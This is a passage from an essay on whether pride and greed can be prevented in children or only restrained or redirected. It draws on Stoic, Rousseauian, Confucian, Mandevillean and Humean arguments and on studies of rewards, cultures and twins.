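The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, thought that passions depend on judgements. When something strikes a person as good or bad, she either accepts that impression or doesn't, and a passion is the acceptance of a false one. In Stoic ethics, only virtue is truly good. Money and reputation, which one may reasonably prefer to have, are not needed to live well. Cicero's *Tusculan Disputations* (45 BC) reports a Stoic definition of avarice as a strong and deeply rooted belief that money is very much worth pursuing. If greed is a belief, someone who never accepts that belief will never be greedy.

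In *On Anger*, the Roman Stoic Seneca applies this theory in detail to the passion of anger. He argues that anger needs the mind's approval. A man who has the impression that someone has wronged him becomes angry only if he also judges that the other person ought not to have done it and that he ought to have revenge. Seneca says this thought is too complicated to arise without the mind's agreement.

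Seneca accepts the objection that people flare up before they have judged anything. He says the first jolt is involuntary and even the wise feel it, just as people shiver under cold water or yawn when someone else yawns. Brave soldiers turn pale as they arm for battle, and readers bristle at Mark Antony for having Cicero killed, though the murder happened long ago. These reactions are "first movements", which come before a passion. Next comes a voluntary thought, such as "I should be avenged, since I've been harmed", which the person can still reject by reasoning. The person may eventually want revenge whether it is right or not, and by then reasoning can no longer control the anger.

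The same steps can describe pride, though Seneca doesn't apply them to it here. The girl hears applause and feels a warm jolt. Then she thinks that she is better than the other children and that they should treat her that way. If she accepts this thought, she starts to look for chances to prove it. If she instead reflects that she only spelled a word correctly, the jolt fades. The Stoics claim that someone who always did this would still feel the jolts but would not become proud.

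Whether that is possible depends on how people learn. In the theory of learning described earlier, the warm jolt is itself a reward, so it should strengthen the desire for applause whatever the girl thinks of it afterwards. Seneca treats the jolt as harmless unless she accepts what it suggests. Byrnes's theory partly supports him, because a girl whose mind is on the word rather than the audience might come to love spelling instead of applause. But she would have to direct her attention in advance, because the reward arrives before she can correct her judgement. Seneca says that practice and constant watchfulness will "perhaps" weaken the jolts themselves.

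Seneca is much more confident that discipline can remove anger altogether, and he cites people who have trained themselves to give up wine or sex, never to smile, or to walk a tightrope. These examples show impressive self-control, but a man who has given up wine may still want it every evening. To support his claim, Seneca needs examples of people Aristotle would call temperate, who don't have the bad desire at all. Most of his examples are of people Aristotle would call continent, who have the desire and resist it. Seneca also cites how hard tightrope walkers work for so little glory, but they usually perform for an audience, so glory may motivate them more than he allows.

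The Stoics believed that reason develops during childhood, so small children cannot yet examine their judgements. Seneca therefore gives parents practical advice. He sets two goals, to avoid becoming angry and to do no wrong when angry, which amount to prevention with suppression as a fallback. He thinks that prevention works best in childhood, because it is easier to train a young mind than to curb faults that have grown up with it. Some of his advice would suit a family worried about pride or greed:

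- Children should compete with friends, so that they get used to wanting to win without wanting to hurt anyone.
- A child who wins may be glad but should not strut, because gladness can grow into conceit.
- Nobody should flatter her.
- She should see her parents' wealth but not have the use of it, and should eat and dress like her companions.

Seneca admits that training has limits. He thinks people are born with different mixtures of hot, cold, wet and dry elements, and that nobody can change their mixture. Those with fiery natures anger easily. The physics is obsolete, but many people would still accept that temperament is partly inborn. Seneca also tells of a boy who grew up in Plato's house, returned to his parents, and saw his father shouting. The boy remarked that he had never seen this at Plato's. Seneca has no doubt that the boy copied his father sooner than he had copied Plato.

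### Keeping comparison away

Rousseau thought that pride had a cause outside the child, which an educator could remove. His *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755) distinguishes two kinds of self-love. *Amour de soi* is the concern that every animal has for its survival and comfort. *Amour-propre* is the need to rank well in other people's eyes, and it arises only when people compare themselves with others.

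Rousseau imagines the first humans living alone in the forest. They could be hungry or frightened, but they could not be vain because they had nobody to compare themselves to. Then families settled near one another and began to gather around a large tree to sing and dance. They looked at each other and wanted to be looked at. The best singer, the best dancer and the most handsome came to be valued more than the rest, which he calls the first step towards both inequality and vice. He presents the story as conjecture rather than history. People have probably always lived in groups, so the story is mainly useful as a thought experiment about where pride comes from.

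In *Emile* (1762), Rousseau imagines raising a boy so that this step comes as late as possible. A tutor looks after Emile from infancy, mostly in the country. While Emile is small, the tutor tries to make him depend on things instead of on anybody's will. When Emile breaks his bedroom window, for example, nobody scolds or forgives him, and he sleeps in the draught. He learns from the cold that he shouldn't break windows, and he doesn't learn to care what people think of him.

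Rousseau complains that other educators rely on rivalry, envy and vanity to make children work. Once Emile is old enough to reason, his tutor allows him no rivals, even in running. Instead the tutor records his height, the ditch he can jump and the load he can carry, and shows him the difference a year later, so that Emile can want to improve without wanting anyone else to do worse. His first book is *Robinson Crusoe*, which teaches him to value things as a man alone on an island would, so that iron matters more to him than gold. This is also meant to protect him from greed, at least the kind that comes from wanting to impress people.

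Emile's protection against vanity is fragile. At a fair, he and his tutor see a conjurer make a wax duck follow a piece of bread across a basin of water. They work out that the trick uses a magnet, and Emile returns to perform it before the crowd. People clap, the conjurer invites him back the next day, and Emile is thrilled with himself. The next day, the conjurer has an assistant hidden under the table with a stronger magnet, so the duck swims away from Emile and everybody laughs. Rousseau concludes that a tutor must watch closely for the first sign of vanity. But the episode also supports his opponents, because one round of applause brought out Emile's vanity despite years of careful education.

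Rousseau thinks that even Emile will develop *amour-propre* in adolescence, mainly because of love. To be loved, a young man must seem more lovable than others, so he has to compare himself with them, and once he does, he wants to come first. A tutor could prevent this only by keeping him from love and friendship, but Emile is supposed to marry and live among other people. Rousseau adds that *amour-propre* can never be fully satisfied, because it makes us want other people to prefer us to themselves, which they cannot do because each wants the same.

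At this point the tutor starts to redirect the desire. He arranges for Emile to notice suffering before luxury, so that comparing himself with others makes him feel pity more often than envy. Emile then reads history and sees how unhappy ambitious people are. The new danger is that he may conclude he is wiser than everyone else. Rousseau thinks that argument cannot cure vanity and that perhaps only experience can, so the tutor lets flatterers and cheats make a fool of Emile. Rousseau hopes that Emile will eventually extend his concern for himself to other people, which he says turns *amour-propre* into a virtue.

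Rousseau claims that pride can be mostly absent in childhood and transformed later. The delay matters because Emile, his imagined pupil, already has pity, good judgement and few needs when he begins to feel it. In *Rousseau's Theodicy of Self-Love* (2008), Frederick Neuhouser argues that *amour-propre* is a desire for some standing in the eyes of others. It need not be a wish for superiority, since being respected as an equal could satisfy it. On this reading, Rousseau has a better claim to have prevented pride, because what remains in Emile is a wish for respect that everyone can have at once.

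Hardly anybody could follow Rousseau's plan in *Emile*. It takes one adult's full attention for about twenty years, and the tutor secretly stages many of the events Emile learns from. The spelling champion has a grandmother, a cousin and a classroom, so she would start comparing herself with others long before the plan allows.

### Strengthening kindness first

Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, says in the book that bears his name that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, and not out of hope of pleasing the child's parents or winning praise from neighbours and friends. He infers that people are born with the beginnings of goodness, which he calls sprouts. Compassion, he says, grows into benevolence, shame into righteousness, deference into propriety, and the sense of right and wrong into wisdom.

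Mencius's example bears on whether all decency comes from the desire for approval, because he explicitly rules out that motive. It appeals to the reader's experience rather than to an experiment, but the word "suddenly" strengthens it for the same reason that Aristotle trusted reactions to sudden danger. Byrnes could also accept the example and explain it by his Sympathy Reward.

Mencius compares people's good tendencies to sprouts that need care. He tells of a farmer who killed his seedlings by pulling on them to help them grow. He also describes a mountain left bare because people cut down its trees and cattle ate the new shoots. Visitors assume that nothing ever grew there, and he thinks people make the same mistake when they assume that a cruel man never had any good tendencies. He expects most people to stay good only if they have a secure livelihood, and remarks that young men behave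 worse in years of bad harvest. If he is right, a government could prevent some greed by ensuring that people have enough to eat.

Mencius hopes that people can outgrow bad desires. When King Xuan of Qi spared an ox because he couldn't bear its frightened look as it went to sacrifice, Mencius urged him to extend the same feeling to his subjects. When the king confessed that he was too fond of wealth to govern well, Mencius told him that this was no obstacle as long as he let his people enjoy wealth too. This advice channels the king's desire, and elsewhere Mencius recommends only that people have few desires. He also says that everyone wants honour, and his remedy is to point out that a powerful man can take back the honours he gives, while anyone can have the honour that comes from being good. So he claims that greed and pride can become weak and harmless, but not that they can be absent.

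Xunzi, writing in the third century BC, thought this was far too optimistic. He argued that people are born with a love of gain and a tendency to envy, and that they will end up fighting if they simply follow these. Two brothers with property to divide will quarrel over it if they do what comes naturally, but if ritual and moral training have shaped them, they might give it up even to strangers. He compared the training to steaming and pressing a crooked piece of wood until it is straight.

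Xunzi doesn't think training removes the desires. He says a humble gatekeeper cannot get rid of his desires and an emperor cannot satisfy all of his. He thinks people who want to abolish desires, or even reduce their number, have merely failed to learn how to guide them. What matters is whether the mind approves of acting on a desire, as when someone who badly wants to live chooses to die for what is right. Ritual helps by settling who is entitled to what, so that people can satisfy many desires without fighting. So each of the brothers might still want the whole estate.

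But Xunzi describes advanced students who love what is right more than their eyes love beautiful colours. They seem to have acquired a new desire, and interpreters disagree about how it could come from a nature he calls bad. David Wong, in *Xunzi on Moral Motivation* (1996), argues that the training must build on inborn feelings that already support morality, such as love for one's family and grief at their deaths. This reading brings Xunzi closer to Mencius, but Xunzi is still less hopeful about greed. He expects it to stay and relies on stronger loves and firm rules to control it.

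### Can praise teach modesty?

All these plans face a practical difficulty. Parents who want a modest child usually praise her for modesty and frown when she boasts. If that works, it is because she cares what they think of her. They may therefore be strengthening the desire they hoped to prevent, and she may start trying to be the most modest girl in the family. Bernard Mandeville had built much of his account of morality on this suspicion decades before Rousseau wrote *Emile*.

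The defenders of upbringing partly saw that teaching virtue through praise and shame can encourage pride. Seneca warns that praise gives a child spirit and confidence but also makes her arrogant, and that even an attentive parent can confuse the two results at first. Aristotle says that citizen soldiers stand firm because they want honour and fear disgrace, and he ranks this as the nearest thing to true courage. Mencius counts shame among his four sprouts of virtue. Rousseau did the most to avoid the problem by replacing scolding with natural consequences, such as letting a child who breaks his bedroom window feel the cold, but this can't teach a child to be generous.

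Aristotle gives the beginnings of a reply in Book IV, where he writes that shame is more a feeling than a virtue and suits only the young, who make many mistakes and need something to hold them back. Myles Burnyeat, in *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980), develops this into an account of how children learn. Shame and the wish for praise get a child to do good things, and by doing them she discovers that she enjoys them. She can then do them for the enjoyment and no longer needs the praise. MacIntyre's chess player similarly starts playing for candy and ends up caring about chess.

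This reply is good but incomplete. The adult can stop handing out candy and see whether the child still wants to play fairly. Nobody can stop people from admiring generosity, so it is much harder to find out whether a generous woman still depends on admiration. Even she may not know. If Byrnes is right about imagined approval, some of the satisfaction she gets from a good deed may be the pleasure of picturing how it would look to others.

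A better reply is that wanting approval is different from wanting to be above others, and parents can use the first desire without encouraging the second. A father can tell his daughter that her brother stopped crying because she sat with him. This approves of what she did and draws her attention to her brother, without comparing her with anyone. If he tells her that she is the kindest of his children, he gives her a rank to defend. Emile's tutor makes the same distinction when he compares the boy's height and jumps only with his own from the year before. And if Mencius is right that anyone would feel alarm at seeing a child about to fall into a well, the girl already cares a little about her brother's distress for its own sake, so her father only has to direct her attention to a motive she already has.

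This answers the charge that moral teaching must produce pride, but anyone who gives this answer can't also claim that the teaching prevented the desire for approval. The answer also depends on approval being easy to get. When the girl's father is tired and has time to listen to only one of his children, she has a reason to want to be chosen, however carefully he words his praise.

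## Arguments that such desires can only be restrained or redirected

A tired father could also stop trying to keep his children from wanting to be chosen, and manage that desire instead. He could restrain it by punishing them for shoving, or redirect it by promising to listen first to whichever child lets the other finish. Many writers have thought that pride and greed, too, can only be restrained or redirected.

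In *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), the economist Albert Hirschman argues that by the seventeenth century many European thinkers no longer trusted preaching or philosophy to restrain destructive desires, and looked for something stronger. Some relied on force. Others wanted to set a fairly harmless desire against a dangerous one. Still others hoped to harness a desire, so that people would satisfy it in ways that benefit everybody. The first two approaches suppress the dangerous desire, while the third channels it.

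### Force

Hirschman traces the reliance on force to Augustine and the Reformation theologian John Calvin, who both said the state should stop sinful people from acting on their worst desires. Force doesn't require anyone to become better. If a girl loses her pudding whenever she boasts, she will probably stop boasting at dinner, even if she is no less proud.

It would be hard to punish her for leaving her certificate on the table, and the same is true of most proud or greedy conduct. Somebody also has to apply the force, and Hirschman points out that the sovereign may be too lenient or too cruel. Immanuel Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim* (1784), writes that man is an animal who needs a master, but that the master will be another man who needs one too. Kant concludes that nothing completely straight can be made from wood as crooked as people are made of, whereas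 Xunzi thought training could straighten it.

### One desire against another

Baruch Spinoza argued in his *Ethics* (1677) that only a stronger, opposite emotion can restrain an emotion. If so, telling a greedy man that greed is wrong won't curb his greed unless it makes him ashamed or afraid.

Augustine, a North African bishop, asks in *City of God*, which he began a few years after the Goths sacked Rome in 410, why God let the pagan Romans build so great an empire. He answers that they wanted honour and glory so badly that they suppressed their desire for wealth and many other vices. They encouraged the love of praise rather than trying to resist it, because they thought it useful to the state.

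Augustine still calls the love of praise a vice, which people mistake for a virtue because it restrains worse ones. In the next chapter he argues that Christians should root it out. He admits that it still tempts even people who have made good progress, and says that they should at least love what is right more than they love glory. So he recommends restraint only as second best. He also saw that the Roman method fails with anyone who wants to dominate others and doesn't care what they think of him, such as the emperor Nero.

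In the eighteenth century, some writers reversed the Roman arrangement, hoping that greed, under the more respectable name of interest, could restrain the love of glory. Kings who wanted glory started wars, whereas merchants who wanted money had reasons to be careful and keep the peace. John Maynard Keynes still made a similar argument in 1936, writing that it was better for a man to tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow citizens.

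Setting desires against each other has a drawback, because the desire that does the restraining has to stay strong. Romans who lived for glory kept needing wars to win it in. According to *Homo Politicus* (2016), Hirschman thought that the hope of taming people through commerce was too optimistic and that the picture of human motives behind it was too simple. Public Books' *B-Sides*, an essay on his book, reports that some nineteenth-century observers had noticed the danger that people who care more about comfort than freedom may accept a despot as long as they keep getting richer.

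### Giving pride something useful to do

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch doctor in London, went further than the defenders of commerce by claiming that pride produces virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville* explains that an essay in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) traces ideas of virtue to skilful politicians who used pride and shame to make people behave well.

In the essay, these politicians notice that everyone, however savage or low, enjoys praise and dislikes contempt. So they tell people that humans are far nobler than animals, and that the best people master their appetites for the good of others. Only contemptible people, they say, do whatever they feel like. Nobody wants to be contemptible, so even the greediest begin to hide their greed and speak well of self-denial. Mandeville concludes that the moral virtues are "the Political Offspring which Flattery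 begot upon Pride".

He thinks nurseries work the same way. When a small girl makes a clumsy curtsy, her nurse exclaims that she is a fine lady and curtsies better than her sister Molly. Molly, who is four years older and curtsies well, is close to tears until somebody whispers that the praise is only meant to please the baby. Then she is proud to know the secret and joins in the flattery. The little girl learns manners and Molly learns to be gracious, both because they are proud.

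But the nurse chooses to compare the sisters, so the story doesn't prove that all teaching through praise depends on rivalry.

In a later volume, Mandeville distinguished self-love, the instinct to preserve oneself, from what he called self-liking. Liberty Fund (2020) describes self-liking as a tendency to overvalue oneself that constantly needs other people's approval to confirm it. Byrnes's Approval Reward is similar, except that Byrnes doesn't assume people overrate themselves. Mandeville also anticipated the idea of imagined approval. He says that someone who does good in secret is rewarded by the pleasure of contemplating her own worth, and that this pleasure is a sign of pride.

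With this addition, the theory becomes hard to test, because pride can explain a woman's gift of money whether she gives it in front of her neighbours, for their applause, or anonymously, to applaud herself. Mandeville discusses one case that pride doesn't explain. He says that saving a baby who is about to fall into a fire deserves no credit, because the rescuer is only sparing himself the pain of watching. But this pain has nothing to do with praise, so he concedes the point Mencius wanted to make with the child at the well.

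*Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), gives another reason to doubt that politicians could have invented morality. Hume agrees that they encourage people to admire justice, but argues that they can only extend feelings people already have. If people had no natural sense of right and wrong, he says, "honourable" and "blameable" would mean no more to them than words in an unknown language.

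Kant would keep pride and greed because they make people develop their talents. He thinks people have an "unsociable sociability", meaning that they want to live together but each wants everything his own way. Because they want honour, power and possessions, they try to win a place among neighbours they can neither stand nor leave. Without this friction, Kant says, they would be as gentle as the sheep they tended and would accomplish about as much. He compares them to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because each has to reach past the others for light, while trees standing alone grow crooked. According to *Good out of evil* (2009), this argument rests on Kant's belief that nature intends human abilities to develop fully in the species, though not in any single person.

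Kant may be right that rivalry has driven much human achievement, but his argument doesn't rule out that curiosity or the love of good work could have driven it too. A pupil who would stop practising if nobody ranked her fits his account better than one who practises for the music. Kant also doesn't want the quarrelling to last for ever. According to the interpretation in Philosophy Now, people learn moral laws from their conflicts, and conflict eventually ends. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant says that even a race of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent enough to see that they would all gain from general laws.

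### When greed keeps a promise

Hume argues that only greed can restrain greed, "by an alteration of its direction". He worries about greed more than vanity, envy or revenge because it is "insatiable, perpetual, universal". He considers vanity a bond between people, and he says that envy and revenge arise only now and then, against particular persons. Kindness towards strangers is too weak to control greed, and most other desires strengthen it, since money helps to satisfy them. But people who grab whatever they can will wreck the society that makes them richer, so a greedy person who thinks for a moment will leave her neighbours' property alone as long as they leave hers alone.

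Hume says people can follow a rule about property without promising each other anything, just as two men rowing a boat keep in time because each sees that the other is doing so. He thinks the rule is so obvious that every parent lays it down to keep peace among the children. He also says that it doesn't matter whether self-interest is a virtue or a vice, because it restrains itself.

Later in the *Treatise*, Hume discusses two farmers who need each other's help, an example that Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) covers for students. One farmer's crop needs harvesting today and the other's tomorrow, and each job takes two people. The names and numbers that follow are invented. If Ben helps Ann today, he saves grain worth 5 to her. Helping him tomorrow would require work worth 2 from her and save him grain worth 5. Ben helps her because she has promised to return the favour.

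By tomorrow Ann's grain is in the barn. If she is purely greedy, she will ask only what breaking her promise would cost her later. Suppose Ben would never help her again, and that after each harvest there is a probability w that the two will still be neighbours at the next one. Every further year of helping each other is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to Ann, so on average the future is worth

3w + 3w² + 3w³ + … = 3w / (1 − w)

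If w is 0.9, her future with Ben is worth 27, so she would be foolish to give it up to save 2. If w is 0.3, that future is worth about 1.3, so she stays at home. Greed gives her a reason to keep the promise whenever w is above 0.4.

If Ann is moving away in the autumn, this harvest is their last, so w is zero and she has no selfish reason to help Ben. Ben may know this and refuse to help her that year. Neither then has anything to gain from behaving well the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Two greedy farmers who know exactly when their partnership will end may therefore never start helping each other. Real neighbours cooperate more, partly because they seldom know when they will part and can't be sure that the other is purely greedy.

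**Secrecy.** Ann might lie that she has hurt her back. If Ben believes her, he will keep helping, and she will have saved 2. Suppose w is 0.9 and Ben finds out with probability q. Her expected loss from being found out is then 27q, so she gains by lying whenever q is below about 7%. Hume sees a related problem in large societies, where a single breach does so little visible damage that people easily forget their interest in avoiding it.

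**Unequal power.** Now suppose Ann has several strong sons and can make Ben work for her. She gets 5 a year without helping him and only 3 if she helps, so greed never gives her a reason to help, however long they remain neighbours. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us and they could own nothing against our will. He adds that Europeans were tempted to see Native Americans this way, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

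So greed leads people to restrain themselves only while others can notice a wrong and penalize it. Hume allows that nobody would need this restraint if nature supplied everything in abundance, or if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. But abundance wouldn't calm greed that comes from a desire for admiration.

Hume tries to explain why people should be honest even when they could cheat in secret. He imagines a "sensible knave", who is generally honest but cheats whenever he can do it safely. Hume replies that an honest person values peace of mind and couldn't bear to look back on such a life. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether this is a complete answer. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) argues that the reply fails and that Hume knew this, but offered it because it is generally true and benefits society.

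Hume's reply to the knave relies on pride, or at least self-respect, and no longer on greed, since it works only on people who want to think well of themselves. In the *Treatise* he says this desire often comes from parents, who teach their children from infancy that honesty is honourable and cheating is base. The feeling can become almost as firm as the ones people are born with. Hume's argument therefore depends on moral upbringing in just those cases where greed gives people no reason to be honest.

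### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

Adam Smith thought that the wish to think well of oneself differs from ordinary pride. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he says that people naturally want not only to be praised but to be praiseworthy, the sort of person whom others would rightly praise, even if nobody does. He denies that this desire comes entirely from the love of praise. He argues that if nature had given people only the love of praise, they would have wanted only to appear fit for society, and that they needed the desire to be praiseworthy in order to want to be fit for it.

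As evidence, Smith says that a woman who wears make-up should get little pleasure from compliments on her complexion. He also says that many mathematicians hardly care how the public receives their work because they can be sure their results are right, while poets crave applause because they lack that certainty. The playwright Racine was so hurt by the cool reception of *Phèdre* that he decided to stop writing for the stage. If Smith is right, some of the desire for praise is a desire for reassurance, which clear standards could reduce.

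Suppose the judges of a spelling contest mishear a letter and give a girl the prize her cousin should have won. She will take it home if she only wants admiration, but if she wants to deserve admiration, the prize will embarrass her and she may tell the judges. Telling them would show that she wants more than applause from the people in the room, but not where that desire came from. Byrnes could explain it by saying that she imagines how an honest person would look at her if he knew everything. That imagined observer can't be fooled, so wanting his approval could give her a reason to be good as well as to seem good. Smith's argument that society needs a separate desire to deserve praise therefore doesn't prove that people are born with one.

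Whether this desire redirects pride or replaces it depends on whether she wants to deserve more admiration than her cousin does. If so, she is still proud and only judges herself by a stricter standard. If she would be just as content for both of them to deserve it, she no longer wants to be above anyone, even if she still cares about approval. Smith allows for both possibilities. In arguing against Mandeville, he distinguishes the vain man, who wants praise he hasn't earned, from the man who wants esteem for real merit and the man who wants to do what is honourable. He calls only the first vain, but admits that the second resembles him, since both want other people's esteem.

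### Can rewards weaken good motives?

If people have some good motives from the start, rewarding good conduct could damage those motives. Warneken and Tomasello tested this with 36 German children in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008). An adult at a desk dropped a pen or a paper ball and tried unsuccessfully to reach it, and the child could pick it up and hand it over. Each time they helped, the adult gave a third of the children a cube they could drop into a machine to make a jingling sound. She thanked and praised another third, and took the object from the rest without saying anything.

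Once a child had helped five times, the adult stopped giving cubes and praise. An assistant also put a musical toy in the far corner, so the child had to leave the toy to help. Children whom the adult had ignored helped in 89% of the trials. Those she had praised helped in 81%, which was not reliably different. Those who had received cubes helped in only 53%.

Ordinary learning from reward doesn't explain this. Under the simple rule used earlier for boasting, cubes would raise the value of helping, and once the cubes stopped, that value would fall back to its old level but not below it. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that the children came to see helping as a means of getting something. The children may also have been disappointed. The experimenters tested only twelve children per group, all of whom already helped readily, in a single session. Ten of the twelve children who had received cubes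 still helped at least sometimes.

Later work partly supports the result. In *Extrinsic rewards diminish costly sharing in 3-year-olds* (2016), children who had received a material reward for sharing equally were later less willing to share when it left them with less than children who had received praise or nothing. The researchers also found that the children weren't simply retaliating against their partner for ending the rewards. Zapata's student thesis, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), repeated the helping experiment with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This is a weak test of the original result, since most of the toddlers in that experiment had helped less often rather than stopped.

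Psychologists have argued for decades about how often rewards reduce people's interest in an activity. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found that children aged three to five who liked drawing drew less in their free time after drawing for a promised reward. Judy Cameron and David Pierce reviewed 96 experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards rarely do harm. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan replied in 1999 with a review of 128 experiments, in which people generally spent less free time on interesting activities after receiving material rewards they had expected. They objected that the earlier review had mixed interesting tasks with boring ones, in which people had no interest to lose. In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko accepted that material rewards can reduce interest in enjoyable tasks when people expect them and the rewards depend only loosely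 on how well they do. They still denied that the harm is general, and found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks.

The two camps therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Paying a child to help is risky if the child already likes helping, but may do some good if the child never helps, as Warneken and Tomasello also say.

Fines can have a similar effect on adults. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that when six Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled. It stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting apparently began to treat her time as something they could buy. Behavioral Scientist's *Infans economicus* concludes from the toddler experiment that incentives which appeal to self-interest can't replace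 concern for other people.

These findings count more against managing people through greed than through pride. Payment made children less helpful, but praise didn't, at least when an adult only said thank you without comparing the child with anyone. The findings also count against Mandeville's claim that flattery produces virtue. According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), toddlers help whether or not anyone is watching or thanks them, and even when the person hasn't noticed that she needs help, whereas preschoolers and adults are more sensitive to an audience. Children seem to start with a kinder motive and later add the wish to look good.

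## What studies of cultures, twins, families and communes show

If children develop the wish to look good as they grow up, some societies or families might raise children who never develop it. Researchers have looked for such differences between cultures and families, and a few communities have tried to create them.

### What people are proud of

Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, tested whether pride follows what other people value. According to the University of Oxford's *Is pride a sin or an incentive?*, more than 2,000 people in 16 countries read 25 short descriptions of someone who was, say, generous, trustworthy or good-looking. One group rated how positively they would view that person, and a separate group rated how proud they would be if the description fitted them. In every country, the second group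 said they would be proudest of the qualities that the first group valued most. Excitement, amusement and happiness didn't follow the first group's ratings. Japanese participants said they would feel as proud as anyone else, although some psychologists had expected less individual pride in Japan.

People in these countries see much of the same media, so they could have learned the pattern from one another. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies*, therefore ran a similar experiment with 567 adults in ten small communities, including foragers who also garden in Nicaragua, herders in Siberia and villagers in Mauritius who live partly by fishing. On average, pride correlated at 0.66 with what people in the same community valued and at 0.29 with what people in the other communities valued, where 1 is a perfect match and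 0 is no match. So people in different communities seem to agree somewhat about what is admirable, but their pride follows local opinion more closely. Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020), in *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?*, repeated the earlier study and met all the criteria for success they had registered in advance.

These studies measured how proud people expected to feel, not what they wanted. *How pride works* came closer to measuring desire. Participants in the United States and India also rated how much each achievement would make them want to tell others, demand better treatment or take on new challenges. These wishes were stronger for achievements that audiences valued more.

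These findings fit the view that pride grows out of approval, and that upbringing mainly determines what people are proud of. They are much weaker evidence about whether pride can be prevented, because the correlations depend on which qualities make people proudest, not on how proud they are. Suppose people in one village rate their pride in generosity, skill and strength at 4, 3 and 2, and people in another rate it at 3, 2 and 1. If both villages value the three qualities in that order, pride follows local opinion equally well in both, even though people in the second are less proud. A community that had nearly got rid of pride could therefore still produce a high correlation.

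Some evidence suggests that the amount of pride people feel varies between cultures. *Individual Pride and Collective Pride* cites earlier research in which people in collectivistic cultures, which put the group first, reported less frequent and less intense pride than people in individualistic ones. This supports the view that upbringing affects pride, but the questions were about personal achievements, and people may also take pride in what their family or team achieves. In *Displaying pride*, Sanchez Hernandez, Hovasapian and Campos (2023) asked 145 young Americans to describe a proud experience, most of them to an imagined rival, loved one or stranger. Latino participants displayed less pride than European Americans, but this could reflect politeness rather than weaker feelings of pride.

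*The spontaneous expression of pride and shame* (Tracy and Matsumoto, 2008) compared photographs of judo fighters at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games, taken just after they had won or lost, when they could hardly plan their reactions. Some of the fighters had been blind from birth and so could never have copied the display from others. They still raised their arms, clenched their fists and expanded their chests when they won, and showed shame when they lost. Sighted losers from highly individualistic cultures showed less shame, and Tracy and Matsumoto suggest that some athletes deliberately hold it back because of cultural norms. In the terms used earlier, this would be suppression of the display rather than prevention.

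This is good evidence that the victory pose is innate. But someone can throw up her arms when she wins without having a lasting desire to beat people, so this isn't evidence that the desire called pride is innate.

### How twin studies separate genes from upbringing

Cultural comparisons cannot show whether a particular family made a particular child proud. Twin studies come closer because they compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually share a home.

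Suppose many pairs of twins fill in a questionnaire about pride, and the scores correlate at 0.50 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. (These numbers are invented.) Let A be the share of the differences between people that comes from genes, C the share that comes from whatever children in the same home have in common, and E the share that comes from everything else. Then:

A + C = 0.50 for identical twins

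½A + C = 0.25 for fraternal twins

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ½A = 0.25, so A is 0.50 and C is 0. In this example, growing up in the same home did not make the twins more alike. E is whatever makes identical twins differ, which is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

Researchers call A the heritability of the trait. It describes differences between people in a particular population and doesn't show whether the trait can be changed. In his later essay *Heritability*, Byrnes points out that the number of arms people have has low heritability, because most of the variation comes from accidents, even though genes build arms. He also repeats the sociologist Christopher Jencks's example of a society that starved and bullied red-haired children, where genes for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence.

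The same could happen with pride. If adults make pretty children vain by fawning over them, the children's vanity will count as genetic in a twin study, because identical twins are equally pretty. Pride could then be highly heritable even if admiration caused all of it.

E also covers several things, including friends, luck, illness and measurement errors, such as a twin filling in the questionnaire on a bad day.

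The home does sometimes make a difference. In *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden*, which covered 423 identical and 408 fraternal pairs, scores for cooperativeness correlated at 0.59 and 0.40 respectively. The same calculation gives 0.38 for genes, 0.21 for the shared home and 0.41 for the rest. For persistence, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.11, which would make the shared-home estimate (C) −0.34, an impossible value. This is probably because some genes have an effect only in combination. Identical twins share every combination but fraternal twins share few, which makes the estimate of C too low.

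Byrnes thinks such combinations matter a lot for personality. A twin study could therefore miss a real effect of the home, so he also relies on adoption studies. If siblings who grew up apart are about as similar as siblings who grew up together, the home can't explain much of how people differ.

### Narcissism and greed in twins

The closest thing to pride that twin researchers have measured is narcissism, meaning the ordinary personality trait, not the psychiatric disorder. The largest recent study, *Narcissism Runs in Families due to Genetics* (2026) by Mitja Back and colleagues, used answers from 6,715 people in Germany, including more than 1,300 pairs of twins and their siblings, parents and partners. The twins were about 15, 21 or 27. Adults rated statements that come very close to the desire called pride, such as "I tend to want others to admire me" and "I tend to seek prestige and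 status", which ScienceAlert quotes in *Large twin study reveals a surprise about narcissism*.

Genes accounted for about half of the differences in narcissism, individual experiences for the other half, and the shared home for almost nothing. Parents and children resembled each other, but only because of their genes. Petrova (2026), in *Narcissism runs in the family, but not because of parenting*, adds that narcissistic parents may have slightly discouraged the trait in their children, though the researchers are cautious about this. They had expected genes to matter more in the older groups, since adults can choose surroundings that suit them, but found no clear difference.

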